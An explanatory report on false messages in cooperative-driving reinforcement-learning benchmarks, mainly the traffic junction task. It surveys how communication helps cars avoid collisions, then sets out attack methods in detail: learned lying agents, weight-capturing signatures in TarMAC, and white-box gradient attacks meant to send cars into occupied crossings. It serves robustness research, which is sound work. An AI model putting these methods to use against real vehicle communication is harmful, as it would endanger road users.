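# False messages between cooperating vehicles: what traffic-junction and driving benchmarks show

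## What is the traffic junction task, and why do its cars need messages?

Two cars approach a crossing from different roads, and neither can see the other. If both drive on, they may collide. Each could send the other its position in a short radio message. Radio communication between a vehicle and other vehicles or roadside equipment is called V2X. It creates a new weakness, because a car that brakes or drives on in response to a message will do the same when the message is false. Researchers use simulation to study this weakness safely.

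The traffic junction is one of the simplest of these simulations. Cars move cell by cell over a grid, choosing at each step whether to drive or brake, and must not enter the same cell. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) devised it in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* to test CommNet, a neural network in which each car receives the average of what the others send. *When to Communicate* (2026) places CommNet among the first deep-learning systems to learn communication. The scores below come from papers published from 2016 to 2023. These papers show how the benchmark began and how much true messages help in it, but not the best results today.

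### Learning by trial and reward

Researchers call each car's learned controller an agent. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it sees and the messages it receives into an action. Here the policy is a neural network, in effect a long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers.

The cars' policy is learned through training. At the start, the network's adjustable numbers are random, and the cars run into each other. After every step, the simulator issues a reward, a number that falls when things go badly. A training algorithm changes the network so that later episodes, or runs of the simulation, collect a higher total reward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used a method called policy gradient. For each action in a finished episode, the algorithm adds up the rewards that came afterwards and subtracts the total that the network had predicted for that situation. It then makes the action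 more likely next time if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. Training took about 8.6 million episodes and lasted between a few hours and a few days.

Each car observes only its own position, its route and the contents of the nearest cells. Messages from other cars can provide information about the rest of the map. In CommNet, a message is a list of real numbers. The cars learn what the numbers mean during training, and no programmer tells them to report their positions. Because the numbers can vary smoothly, the training algorithm can calculate how a slight change in one car's message would have altered another car's choice, and it adjusts the sender accordingly.

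Cars can learn to send messages that work like reports of their location, and the receiving car's braking depends on these messages. Sukhbaatar and colleagues ran trained cars two at a time and recorded every message sent when one of them braked. Most messages in the task were close to zero, which amounts to silence. The rest fell into clusters, and cars sent each cluster's messages from one particular place on the map or from a pair of places. The other car then tended to brake where the two might otherwise have collided.

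### The rules, and the price of waiting

The standard map is a grid of 14 by 14 cells with one four-way junction. At each step, a new car may enter from each of the four directions, up to a limit of ten cars at a time. The simulator randomly assigns each car one of three routes, all of which keep to the right-hand side of the road. The car drives by choosing either "gas", which moves it one cell along its route, or "brake", which leaves it where it is. It sees the 3 by 3 block of cells around it and can send messages to every other car on the map. It disappears when it reaches the end of its route.

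Two cars collide when they occupy the same cell. The collision does not damage or stop either car, but it lowers the reward. An episode lasts 40 steps and counts as a failure if it contains any collisions. The success rate is the share of episodes without collisions and does not measure delay.

The reward does. At step t the whole team receives

r(t) = −10 · C(t) − 0.01 · Σ τᵢ

where C(t) is the number of collisions at that step and τᵢ is the age of car i, meaning the number of steps since it entered. Because the penalty grows with age, a long delay to one car costs more than the same delay shared among several cars with equally long routes. Take a car that enters at the start and stands still for the whole episode. Its ages run from 1 to 40, the sum of those numbers is 820, and the cost is 8.2. That is less than the 10 points for a single collision.

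Ordinary caution carries a far smaller penalty. A car that crosses the map in 14 steps without stopping gets a penalty of 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 14), or 1.05, and braking for one step adds 0.15. Ignoring any delay to cars behind, braking for one step is worthwhile whenever it removes a collision risk of more than about 1.5 per cent. But if ten cars stood still throughout, their total penalty would be 82, about as much as for eight collisions. The cars therefore have to get through the junction, and to do that they need to know when the way is clear.

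### Easy, medium and hard

Sukhbaatar and colleagues added an easier and a harder map to the standard one, which later papers call medium. They also started training with light traffic and raised the arrival rate step by step, because cars learn slowly when traffic is heavy from the first episode. The table lists the final rates.

Other papers reused these maps, some with changes. *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) kept the easy and hard versions unchanged to test a system whose cars learn how much weight to give each incoming message. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (Su, Adams and Beling, 2020) used the same settings but doubled the arrival rate on the hard map. *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020), better known by its method's name, I2C, removed the view of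 neighbouring cells and also changed the traffic.

| Version | Grid | Junctions | Maximum cars | Arrival rate per entry and step | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 7 × 7 | 1, one-way roads | 5 | 0.3 | 3 × 3 |
| Medium, Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 14 × 14 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 3 × 3 |
| Hard, Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 18 × 18 | 4 | 20 | 0.05 | 3 × 3 |
| "Harder", Su and colleagues | 18 × 18 | 4 | 20 | 0.1 | 3 × 3 |
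| Medium, Ding and colleagues | 14 × 14 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | own cell |
| Hard, Ding and colleagues | 18 × 18 | 4 | 20 | 0.03 | own cell |

Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, had already removed the cars' view on all three levels because they wanted a task that cars could not solve without communication. Their system, IC3Net, gives each car its own reward instead of the team's average. It can also learn when to stay silent, but for the traffic junction they turned that feature off and let every car send at every step.

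*AC2C* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) changes the task much further. It puts 20 cars on maps of only 6 by 6 and 9 by 9 cells, doubles the collision penalty to 20 points and limits radio range. Cars in its system can ask for messages relayed by a neighbour. They reached 95.3 per cent success on the small map and 71.9 per cent on the larger one, where TarMAC reached 49.2 per cent. Das and colleagues had reported 97.1 per cent for TarMAC on a "hard" junction in 2019, but the two papers use "hard" for different tasks, so the lower figure does not show that TarMAC's performance declined.

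### How much the messages help

The rest of this report uses two reference scores. The clean score measures how cars perform when every message is true, and the no-communication score measures how cars perform when they have trained and driven without any messages. The difference between the two scores is a first estimate of how much communication helps.

In the original experiments, communication reduced failures substantially on two of the three maps. On the medium map, using a network with memory (an LSTM), independent cars failed in 9.4 per cent of episodes and CommNet cars in 1.6 per cent. Networks without memory improved more, from 20.6 to 2.2 per cent. On the easy map, the failure rate fell from 15.8 to 0.3 per cent. On the hard map, it fell only from 26.9 to 22.5 per cent. The spread over five training runs there was about 6 points on each side, larger than the difference between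 the two rates, so the result is only weak evidence that CommNet's messages helped on that map.

How much each car could see mattered as much as the road layout. Communication gave a larger advantage when Sukhbaatar and colleagues reduced the cars' view. Even when cars using CommNet could not see any other cells, they succeeded about 90 per cent of the time.

The next table compares the main results as success rates, with the original failure rates converted. Where a paper tested several systems, the last column gives the result for the best one that used messages.

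| Source and level | View | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, easy | 3 × 3 | 84.2% | 99.7% |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, medium | 3 × 3 | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues, hard | 3 × 3 | 73.1% | 78.9% |
| Das and colleagues, easy | 3 × 3 | 84.9% | 99.9% |
| Das and colleagues, hard | 3 × 3 | 74.1% | 97.1% |
| Su and colleagues, easy | 3 × 3 | 100% | 100% |
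| Su and colleagues, hard | 3 × 3 | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Singh and colleagues, easy | own cell | 30.2% | 93.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, medium | own cell | 3.4% | 89.3% |
| Singh and colleagues, hard | own cell | 47.0% | 72.4% |
| Ding and colleagues, medium | own cell | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| Ding and colleagues, hard | own cell | 48.1% | 92.2% |

The best original result on the hard map, 78.9 per cent, came from a variant of CommNet in which cars hear only their neighbours. TarMAC, by Das and colleagues, reached 84.6 per cent on that map when cars exchanged messages once before each move, and did much better when they exchanged messages twice. Das and colleagues also found that cutting the content of a message from 64 numbers to one made little difference, perhaps because a single real number can hold everything a car needs to report here.

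The column without messages is the strange one, because its success rates range from 3 to 100 per cent on what are nominally the same three levels.

### Why the scores without messages disagree

Cars can avoid many collisions by sight alone. On the easy level, cars with a 3 by 3 view and no messages get through about 85 per cent of episodes in two separate papers, while cars that see only their own cell get through 30 per cent. Ding and colleagues call communication "trivial" once cars have any vision, because seeing one cell away leaves enough time to react. They give this as the reason for their set-up and not as a measured result, but the geometry of the grid supports it. Suppose two cars on crossing roads are about to enter the same cell. One step earlier they are diagonally adjacent, so each is inside the other's 3 by 3 view. Two fixed rules would then keep them apart: never move into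 a cell that another car currently occupies, and at a diagonal let traffic from one agreed road go first. The CommNet cars learned something like the second rule in training, as cars coming from the left never yielded to those from other directions.

Sighted cars without messages still failed in a quarter of the hard episodes that Das and colleagues ran, most likely because they had not learned to drive as well as they could. Su and colleagues kept the same grid, car limit, arrival rate and view, but trained cars without messages using a method called COMA. During training, COMA uses a second network, the critic, which has information about the whole junction. For each car, the critic estimates how well the team will do given the car's action, and compares this with the average over the actions the car could have taken, with the other cars' actions unchanged. The car learns from the difference,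 so it gets credit or blame only for its own part. After training, the cars drive without the critic, each using only its own view. They succeeded in 99.1 per cent of hard episodes, and in the same percentage when the arrival rate doubled. Adding messages raised success to 99.6 per cent at the original arrival rate and 99.3 per cent at the doubled rate.

This result cuts the estimated benefit of messages in the sighted version from 23 points to about half a point. Su and colleagues compared their results with the scores Das and colleagues had published, rather than rerunning TarMAC, so an unreported difference in the simulator could have helped their results. But the finding agrees with the I2C paper's remark about vision, and it is hard to explain if sighted cars need messages.

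Traffic density explains another part of the gap in scores. Cars without a view or messages score 3.4 per cent on Singh and colleagues' medium map and 79.2 per cent on Ding and colleagues' medium map. Singh and colleagues followed the 2016 design, in which each of the four entries produces a car with probability 0.2 per step. That gives an expected 32 arrivals over 40 steps, though the limit of ten cars at a time would turn some away. Ding and colleagues' I2C paper uses a rate of 0.05, which gives an expected 8 arrivals. With a quarter of the arrivals, far fewer pairs of cars can meet, and a car that never brakes will usually avoid a collision.

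Ding and colleagues attribute the gap between their scores and earlier ones to restricted vision and heavier traffic. Their cars do have more restricted vision than TarMAC's, but their traffic looks lighter, at least judging by the arrival rates, which are 0.05 and 0.03 in their paper and were 0.2 and 0.05 in 2016. However, their hard episodes run for 80 steps, which gives more time for something to go wrong.

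Density may also explain why, in the table, Singh and colleagues' cars do better without messages on the hard map than on the medium one. Under the 2016 settings, the hard map has eight entries that each add an average of 0.05 cars per step, for a total of 0.4 spread over four junctions. The medium map sends 0.8 new cars per step towards a single junction. The hard map is harder to learn, with seven routes from each entry, but a car that cannot see others has a better chance of avoiding a collision there.

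CommNet cars without a view succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in the original experiments, but 54.3 per cent of the time when Singh and colleagues retrained them on the medium level, with a spread of 14 points over five runs. The two teams used networks of different sizes and different amounts of training, and either difference could explain the gap. The wide spread also means that some runs learned a usable code and others did not.

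Even true messages can fail to help. In tests by Ding and colleagues, cars that received messages through IC3Net succeeded in 78.1 per cent of medium episodes and 40.5 per cent of hard ones, while cars without messages succeeded in 79.2 and 48.1 per cent. A lower score with true messages than with none is a sign that the cars never learned to use them, and an experimenter would learn little by corrupting such a team's messages.

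Suppose false messages cut the success rate from 97 to 74 per cent in a team whose cars can see their surroundings. By the figures of Das and colleagues, the attack has only cancelled the benefit of communication. By those of Su and colleagues, it has made the cars much worse than properly trained cars that never use messages. When the cars have no view, success depends mostly on messages, and a car that stops trusting them has little else to go on. A collision count under attack is therefore meaningful only alongside the cars' view, the traffic, and the scores with and without communication in the same set-up.

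### What happens when messages go missing

Messages can fail to arrive even when no car lies. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate over Imperfect Channels* (Weil, Ekinci and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Singh and colleagues' no-view version of the task, with two lanes, up to five cars, an arrival rate of 0.3 and episodes of 20 steps. Without messages, the success rate was 30.3 per cent, nearly the same as the earlier baseline. With 128-bit messages and a channel that never dropped any, it rose to 97.0 per cent.

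Then they limited the channel to 512 slots per step. Each car placed its message at a random starting point without knowing what the others did, and if two messages overlapped, both were lost. A 128-digit message can start at only four places in such a channel, so when five cars send at once, at least two messages must overlap. On average, 1.54 messages were lost per step. The amount of data that got through suggests that this was slightly more than half of all messages. Success fell to 64.7 per cent, about midway between the scores with a perfect channel and with no messages.

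The cars did better with shorter messages, which usually arrived, than with longer ones, which arrived half the time. With 32-digit messages, there were sixteen possible starting points, about one message in six was lost, and the success rate was 87.4 per cent.

Weil and colleagues hoped that cars would learn to choose the length of each message, or to send none. On average these cars succeeded in 82.8 per cent of episodes, but the results varied by almost 10 points between training runs, and the researchers judged the method unstable on this task. Cars that chose lengths at random succeeded in 63.2 per cent, even though they lost far fewer messages than cars that always sent 128 digits. Part of the reason is surely that they often sent nothing, which leaves other cars as uninformed as a lost message does.

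The cars in this experiment trained and drove with the same unreliable channel, so they could learn to be cautious when a message didn't arrive. The messages that did arrive were true. If a receiver averages its messages, a loss leaves it with fewer correct ones to average, while a false message shifts the average towards indicating a nonexistent car or missing a real one.

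## How can one false message change another car's decision?

A car cannot directly check a message about a part of the road it cannot see. It combines the message with those from other cars and uses the result to decide whether to drive or brake. The car processes a false message the same way as a true one, so a false message can change the decision. The size of the effect depends on how the car combines messages, which researchers call message aggregation, and on what the attacker can alter.

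### From the message to the brake

Suppose car A is heading north and car B east, and each is one cell short of the cell where their roads cross. Neither can see beyond its own cell. If both move forward, they collide.

In CommNet, car B's observation is a long list of zeros with a 1 at the entries for the car's identity, location and route. B's network encodes this list as 50 numbers, which serve as both B's internal state and its message. Car A combines these numbers with the messages from other cars, then feeds the result and its own internal state into the rest of its network. The last layer outputs one score for gas and one for brake.

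CommNet scores brake and gas, and the car is more likely to take the action with the higher score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The car then picks its action at random according to these probabilities. If brake scores 2 points more than gas, the car drives 12 per cent of the time. If a false message gives gas a 2-point lead instead, the car drives 88 per cent of the time.

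Other systems use Q-learning, in which each score estimates the total reward still to come if the car takes that action. Researchers call the estimate a Q-value, and the car takes the action with the higher one. The junction's penalties, 10 points for a collision and about 0.15 for one step of braking, give an idea of the sizes involved. Leave out everything the two actions have in common, and write p for the chance of a collision if A drives. Good estimates would then be

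Q(gas) = −10 · p

Q(brake) = −0.15

A network does not calculate p separately, but a well-trained one should produce values roughly as if it did. When B truthfully reports that it is about to enter the crossing, p might be 0.9. Gas is then worth −9, and A brakes. If B instead sends the message it would normally send from the far side of the crossing, the estimate of p falls to 0.01, gas is worth −0.1, and A drives. B also drives, since it still follows its normal driving policy, and the two cars end up in the same cell.

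The false message works only if it changes which action has the higher value. Raising the value of gas from −9 to −2 would leave A braking. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same chain in general terms: the false message alters the receiver's combined input, which shifts the Q-values, and the receiver goes wrong when a different action then has the highest Q-value. A false message has to bring the estimated risk below 1.5 per cent to send A into the crossing, but only has to raise it above 1.5 per cent to stop A on an empty road. False alarms should therefore be easier to cause, but they harm the team far less than a collision does.

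The message also has to arrive in time. CommNet cars exchange messages and act within the same step, while TarMAC cars act on messages from the step before. With TarMAC's one-step delay, B would have to send the false message when it is still two cells from the crossing.

### CommNet: one voice in nine

With J cars on the map, the mean message that reaches a CommNet car is

c = (sum of the other cars' messages) / (J − 1)

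With ten cars, each receiver gets the mean of the other nine cars' messages, so an attacker who changes one message by e changes the mean by e/9. For example, if every honest car sends 0 for one of the 50 numbers in its message and the malicious car sends 0.9, the receiver gets 0.1 for that number.

Averaging protects the receiver only if the change to a message is limited. If the eight honest messages add up to S, the malicious car can make the mean c* by sending 9c* − S. For example, if the honest cars all send 0, it can send 8.1 to produce a mean of 0.9. The formula allows this, but if receivers accepted only numbers between −1 and 1, one sender could move the mean by at most 2/9.

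When fewer than ten cars are present, the malicious car supplies a larger share of what each other car receives. With three cars, it supplies half. In the CommNet variant where cars receive messages only from their neighbours, a malicious car has no direct influence on distant cars but more influence on nearby ones than it would if all cars exchanged messages.

Honest cars can also pass a falsehood on. In the version of CommNet with memory, a car's internal state carries over to the next step and becomes its next message. In a rough case, a shift of e/9 in a car's incoming mean shifts its next message by the same amount. If the malicious car repeats its false message, the receiver's second mean shifts by e/9 directly and by another 8e/81 through the other eight honest cars, about 0.21e in total. A trained network may weaken or amplify this effect. The receiver cannot trace the shift to its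 source from the mean alone, because swapping two senders' messages leaves the mean unchanged.

### TarMAC: buying attention

Plain averaging gives a car at the edge of the map as much weight as one about to enter the crossing. TarMAC lets the receiver weight them differently. In the version Das and colleagues describe, each message has two parts: a signature of 16 numbers, which encodes what kind of car the message is for, and a value of 32 numbers, which holds the content. The receiver produces a query, also 16 numbers, from its internal state. It multiplies the query and the signature entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by 4, the square root of 16. The result is the sender's score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

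weight of sender i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all senders)

The receiver then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

If eight honest senders score 0 and a malicious car scores 4, the malicious car gets 54.6 / (54.6 + 8), or 87 per cent, of the weight, because e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1. With a score of 1 it would get 25 per cent, and with a score of 2, 48 per cent. A TarMAC car also gives weight to its own message. If that message scores 0 too, the 87 per cent falls to 86 per cent.

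Small numbers are enough to do this. If every entry of the query and of the signature is 1, the products add up to 16 and the score is 4. The malicious car needs a signature that matches the query, which the receiver never transmits. A white-box attacker, which knows the receiver's network and its parameters, can calculate the query if it also knows the receiver's internal state. Other attackers have to find a suitable signature by trial and error.

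The malicious car's weight falls from 87 per cent to about 47 per cent if one of the eight honest cars is on a collision course with the receiver and also scores 4. That honest car then gets about 47 per cent too. The weights also limit how far a message of ordinary size can move the result. With 87 per cent of the weight, the malicious car moves the result 87 per cent of the way from the honest cars' mean to its own value, compared with 11 per cent under plain averaging. If the value can be any size, the malicious car can produce any result in either design.

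A signature can also make A nearly ignore a message. If B is about to enter the crossing and sends a signature that scores −4 while the others score 0, the weight of B's message drops to 0.2 per cent. The message will then hardly affect what A does, even if its value part is entirely true.

### RIAL: a short list of possible lies

A message can be a symbol from a small fixed set instead of a real number. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced RIAL, in which a car picks its symbol the same way it picks an action. The network produces a Q-value for each action and another for each symbol. With two actions and four symbols, it needs six outputs instead of the eight needed to score every combination. The car chooses the action and the symbol with the highest Q-values, and the other cars receive the symbol as an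 input at the next step.

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, trained RIAL on a small junction with up to five cars and a large one with up to twenty. They gave it four symbols, each a pair of numbers that are either 1 or −1. A malicious car restricted to this set has three false messages to choose from at any step and cannot send other values, such as 8.1. It can still cause a crash. If one symbol has come to mean that the crossing is occupied and another that it is clear, sending the "clear" symbol when the crossing is occupied is enough to make car A drive into car B.

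Standen and colleagues let their attacker shift the pair of numbers by a distance of up to 1, so the receiver may get a pair such as (1, 0.2), which is not one of the four symbols an honest car would send. Neighbouring symbols such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 apart, so the shift can reach at most halfway from one to the other. A receiver that replaced each incoming pair with the nearest valid symbol would therefore undo any shift shorter than 1. Standen and colleagues point out that the attacker could then only replace one symbol with another.

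Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with a version in which cars send symbols. Each car receives a list of the symbols the other cars sent, but not how many cars sent each one. A malicious car can therefore raise a false alarm by adding a symbol to the list, or leave out information about itself, but it cannot remove a warning that an honest car sends.

### Where the attacker sits and whom it reaches

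In Xue and colleagues' setup, the attacker is one of the cooperating cars. It keeps its trained driving policy, so its driving does not reveal that it is malicious. It works out the message it would normally send, and an extra policy then distorts that message. The honest cars do not know which car is malicious, and if there are several malicious cars, they do not coordinate with each other.

Standen and colleagues study a setting where every sender is honest and an attacker changes messages in transit. In real vehicles, a digital signature can expose such changes, but not a false message that a registered car has signed itself.

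A false broadcast reaches every receiver in the same form. An attacker who alters messages in transit can instead target one car and leave the messages to the others unchanged, as Standen and colleagues do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) allow a different change for each pair of sender and receiver in MA3C, the method they present in *Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation*. Ten cars form 90 such pairs (10 × 9). An attacker with that much control could tell car A that car B is waiting and tell B that A is waiting, and both would drive.

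The attacker might also block a message, but a car that notices the missing message can slow down. It can't detect a false message this way, because a message still arrives.

### Small changes to every message, or any change to a few

Experimenters usually limit either the size of the changes or the number of false messages. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, which introduces a method called CroMAC, Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) let the attacker alter every message at every step, but limit the change to each number in a message to ε. They argue that a real attacker could reach all the channels, and that without a limit on size the problem becomes trivial, since the receiver could not rely on any message.

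Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, consider an attacker that can replace up to a set number of the messages a victim receives with any content. The victim does not know which messages are false.

For a malicious car, it seems more realistic to assume a limit on the number of false messages than on how far each one differs from the true message. A car that lies about its position has no reason to stay close to the truth. The cars also invent their own code in training, so a small change to the numbers in a message may greatly change its meaning. A limit on the size of the change makes more sense for interference that has to escape notice, or for radio faults.

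The limits on message changes are also hard to compare between papers. CroMAC's tests cap the change in each number, while Standen and colleagues cap the straight-line length of the whole change. If each of the 32 numbers in a TarMAC value could change by up to ε, the length of the whole change could reach ε · √32, or about 5.7ε.

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (2023) leaves the size unlimited and gives each message a probability p of being false, so the number of false messages varies from step to step around a fixed average. If a car hears nine others, p is 0.2 and each message is falsified independently, an average of 1.8 messages are false per step, and at least five are false in about 2 per cent of steps. Over an episode of 40 steps, the chance that false messages outnumber true ones at least once is about 55 per cent. A defence that needs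 most messages to be true at every step would therefore often lack that majority at some point in an episode, even though four messages in five are true on average.

### What the attacker knows and when it acts

Standen and colleagues assume a white-box attacker to find the worst case. Xue and colleagues consider that too idealistic and assume a black-box attacker, who cannot look inside the receivers' networks. This attacker can still use everything the malicious car has observed, the messages the car receives and the message it was about to send. It also practises against the team during training and learns from the reward. To prepare like this against real vehicles, an attacker would need a good simulator or a lot of time at real junctions.

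An attacker can falsify messages at every step or only at the steps that matter. In the example with cars A and B, only one message decides whether they collide, and falsifying the rest would mainly give a detector more false messages to find. Standen and colleagues compare attacks on roughly 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the steps in an episode.

### Noise is not a lie

Some experiments described as message attacks use only random noise. In *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced every message on a 14 by 14 junction with a random vector, and performance fell by about 60 per cent. They describe the test as a simulation of worst-case corruption, and it is harsh, since no true message gets through. But the random vectors do not depend on where the cars are and are not chosen to send a car into an occupied crossing.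 A deliberate attacker with the same access could do at least as much harm.

Averaging also cancels much of the noise. If each number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 0.29, while the mean of nine such numbers has a standard deviation of 0.10. A car that averages its messages would therefore receive numbers near 0.5 at most steps, regardless of the traffic. With RIAL's four symbols, a random replacement would be correct a quarter of the time.

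A single sender does much less damage with random messages than with learned ones. Xue and colleagues trained a malicious agent against CommNet in a hunting game. At first its messages were effectively noise, and the team's performance did not noticeably drop until the agent had learned which false messages to send. It sent the same number of false messages before and after, so the drop came from choosing them deliberately.

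Lee and colleagues also tested limited bandwidth by rounding the numbers in each message, which cut performance by 10 to 30 per cent. At 2 bits per number, only four levels remain between 0 and 1, so rounding moves no number in that range by more than 1/6. This rounding would satisfy a size limit of 1/6, even though nobody is attacking. An attack is deliberate because the attacker picks the change to suit the situation, and a size limit doesn't measure that.

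### Fixed and adaptive attacks

This literature uses "adaptive" in two senses. *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) uses "learned adaptive attack" for an attack in which a trained network chooses the false messages instead of sending random ones. In the stricter sense, an attack is adaptive when the attacker designs or retrains it to defeat a defence that is already final, so a learned attack that stays the same after the defence is introduced is a fixed attack.

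Xue and colleagues tested both a fixed and an adaptive attack. They first trained a team with true messages, then picked one agent at random and trained it to send harmful ones. Next they froze this attacker and trained a filter to repair its messages, so the filter had to learn only one fixed attack. Finally they froze the filter and trained the attacker again, which made the attack adaptive. In the hunting game, the retrained attacker cut the team's reward by around 20 to 30 per cent despite the filter.

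They report that last step for the hunting game and for combat in the video game StarCraft II, but not for the traffic junction, though they did train attackers and filters in alternation there. MA3C also alternates, using a population of attackers that evolves alongside the team, which gives the team more varied opponents than a single fixed attacker would. But an attacker that stops learning when the team does is still weaker than one that can train further against the finished team.

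### The model in symbols

Researchers usually write the task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication, or Dec-POMDP-Com. "Decentralised" means that each car chooses for itself, and "partially observable" that no car sees the whole map. The model has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | At the traffic junction |
|---|---|---|
| N | the agents | the cars |
| S | the possible states | every car's position, route and age |
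| A | the actions | gas and brake |
| O | what each agent observes of the state | the car's own cell and route, sometimes the neighbouring cells |
| M | the possible messages | lists of numbers, or symbols |
| g | the aggregation rule | a mean, or a weighted sum |
| P | the probabilities of the next state | cars move or wait, and new ones arrive |
| R | the reward | the penalties for collisions and delay |
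| γ | the discount, from 0 up to 1 | how much later rewards count |

The history τᵢ is everything car i has observed and done so far. When all messages are true, the car combines them into cᵢ = g(m₁, m₂, …) and draws its action from its policy, πᵢ(a | τᵢ, cᵢ).

The adversary is a function v that turns each true message m into a message m̂, which may be false. If it leaves a message alone, m̂ = m. The car now computes ĉᵢ = g(m̂₁, m̂₂, …) and draws its action from the same policy as before, πᵢ(a | τᵢ, ĉᵢ). If the size of the change is limited, then ‖m̂ − m‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for the chosen measure of distance. Within its limits, the adversary tries to minimize the expected value of Σ γᵗ · r(t), the team's discounted total reward.

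Collisions and delay both lower the reward, so an adversary with this goal may learn to cause traffic jams, which the success rate does not measure.

Xue and colleagues build the false message by mixing:

m_adv = (1 − w) · m_out + w · d

A malicious car can mix the message it would normally send, m_out, with false content, d. The weight w sets the share of false content, from 0 for the true message to 1 for only false content. For example, if m_out is 1, d is −1 and w is 0.5, the car sends 0. In a group of ten CommNet cars, the receiver averages the messages from the other nine, so its mean changes by w · (d − m_out) / 9, which is −1/9 in this example.

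A small w limits the attacker only if d is limited too. With w = 0.1, a malicious car can still turn a true 1 into −1 by choosing d = −19. Xue and colleagues therefore penalise their attacker in training for the squared distance between m_out and m_adv, which discourages large changes without forbidding them. They also give a simpler formula, m_adv = m_out + d, and MA3C uses the same kind of addition.

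The table sets out the assumptions behind the main attacks on traffic-junction messages.

| Study | Where messages change | Receivers affected | Limit on each change | Messages affected | Attacker's knowledge | Steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | inside a malicious car | all | penalty for distance from the true message | those of one car | black-box, learns from the team's reward | every step |
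| Standen and colleagues | in transit | one victim at a time | total length of 1 | a chosen subset | white-box | roughly 25, 50 or 75% |
| Yuan and colleagues, CroMAC | in transit | all | ε for each number | any or all | uses the network's gradients | any step |
| Yuan and colleagues, MA3C | in transit | all, each with its own change | ε | any or all | senders' observations and the team's reward | any step |
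| Lee and colleagues | in transit | all | none, random replacement | all | none | every step |

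## How are harmful messages chosen, and how many collisions do they cause?

A single car that sends random messages does little harm, so an attacker has to work out which false message will cause trouble at a given moment. It can learn this by trial and error from the team's reward, or calculate it from the victim's network. Researchers have tried both on the traffic-junction benchmark.

### Learning to lie by trial and error

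Xue and colleagues developed the learned attack in 2021. In their test on TarMAC, one malicious car distorts its messages with a small neural network. For each number in the false message, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the car samples from that curve. This randomness lets the attacker try slightly different messages in similar situations and learn which ones are harmful.

The attacker's reward is the team's reward with the sign reversed, so a collision that costs the team 10 points earns the attacker 10. Training uses PPO, a form of policy gradient, and maximises

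J = E[min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)] − α · E[(m_out − m_adv)²]

Here E is an average over many steps. A measures how much better a message turned out for the attacker than the attacker had predicted. ρ is the probability of sending that message after the latest adjustment divided by the probability before it. When A is positive, training raises ρ, making the message more likely. Because ε is 0.5, the clip function removes any gain from raising ρ above 1.5, which keeps one unusually good episode from changing the network too much.

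The last term penalizes distance from the true message. Xue and colleagues set α to only 0.001, so changing one number by 1 adds a penalty of a thousandth of a point. Many versions of PPO rescale A, which changes the comparison with a 10-point collision, but the penalty would probably still be small. The malicious car has a reason to stay close to the truth only when a bigger lie would gain it almost nothing.

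On the easy map, the attack cut TarMAC's success rate from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent, raising failures from about one episode in a thousand to about one in eight. On the hard map, the success rate fell from 94.9 to 88.75 per cent, and failures rose from about one episode in twenty to about one in nine.

The evidence that the attack lowers the score is much firmer for the easy map. Over five runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attacked score on that map is 82.5 to 91.9 per cent, far below the clean score. On the hard map it is 81.5 to 96.0 per cent, which includes the clean score. One malicious car may matter less on the hard map because there are up to twenty cars there, compared with up to five on the easy map.

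These cars could also see the cells around them. Without messages, Das and colleagues' sighted cars succeeded in 84.9 per cent of episodes on the easy map and 74.1 per cent on the hard one. Compared with those scores, the attack removed most of the benefit of communication on the easy map and less than a third of it on the hard one. The success rate doesn't measure how many collisions happened in the failed episodes.

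In the hunting game, the same method cut CommNet's reward by 40 per cent in one version and 33 per cent in another. Xue and colleagues stopped training the attacker once the reward fell to a preset level, so the attacker might have done more damage with longer training.

### Calculating the change from the victim's network

A learned attack needs many practice episodes and works against one particular team. Standen and colleagues use a white-box attacker that doesn't need this practice. It changes some of the messages in transit to one car at a time.

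The attacks targeted two kinds of team, both trained with Q-learning. In the first, called observation sharing, each car sends the others everything it observes. In the second, cars communicate through RIAL, using four symbols. The small map has one junction and up to five cars, and the large map has four junctions and up to twenty. On both maps, cars can see other cars only within a limited range.

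A car has only two actions, so its decision depends on the gap between their Q-values. The attacker calculates the gradient, which measures how much each number in a message affects a chosen quantity, such as this gap. If the gap shrinks by 5 for every unit the message moves in the most sensitive direction, an attacker who may move the message by 1 unit can reverse any decision with a gap below 5.

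Networks are not that regular, so the attacker takes 20 small steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient and moves the message by 0.1 in the best direction. If the message is then more than 1 from the original, the attacker pulls it back to a distance of 1. This method is called projected gradient descent.

The quantity that the attacker tries to increase is called a loss. Standen and colleagues compare three:

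untargeted: L_u = −log( e^Q(best) / Σ e^Q(a) )

maximum: L_m = log( e^Q(worst) / Σ e^Q(a) )

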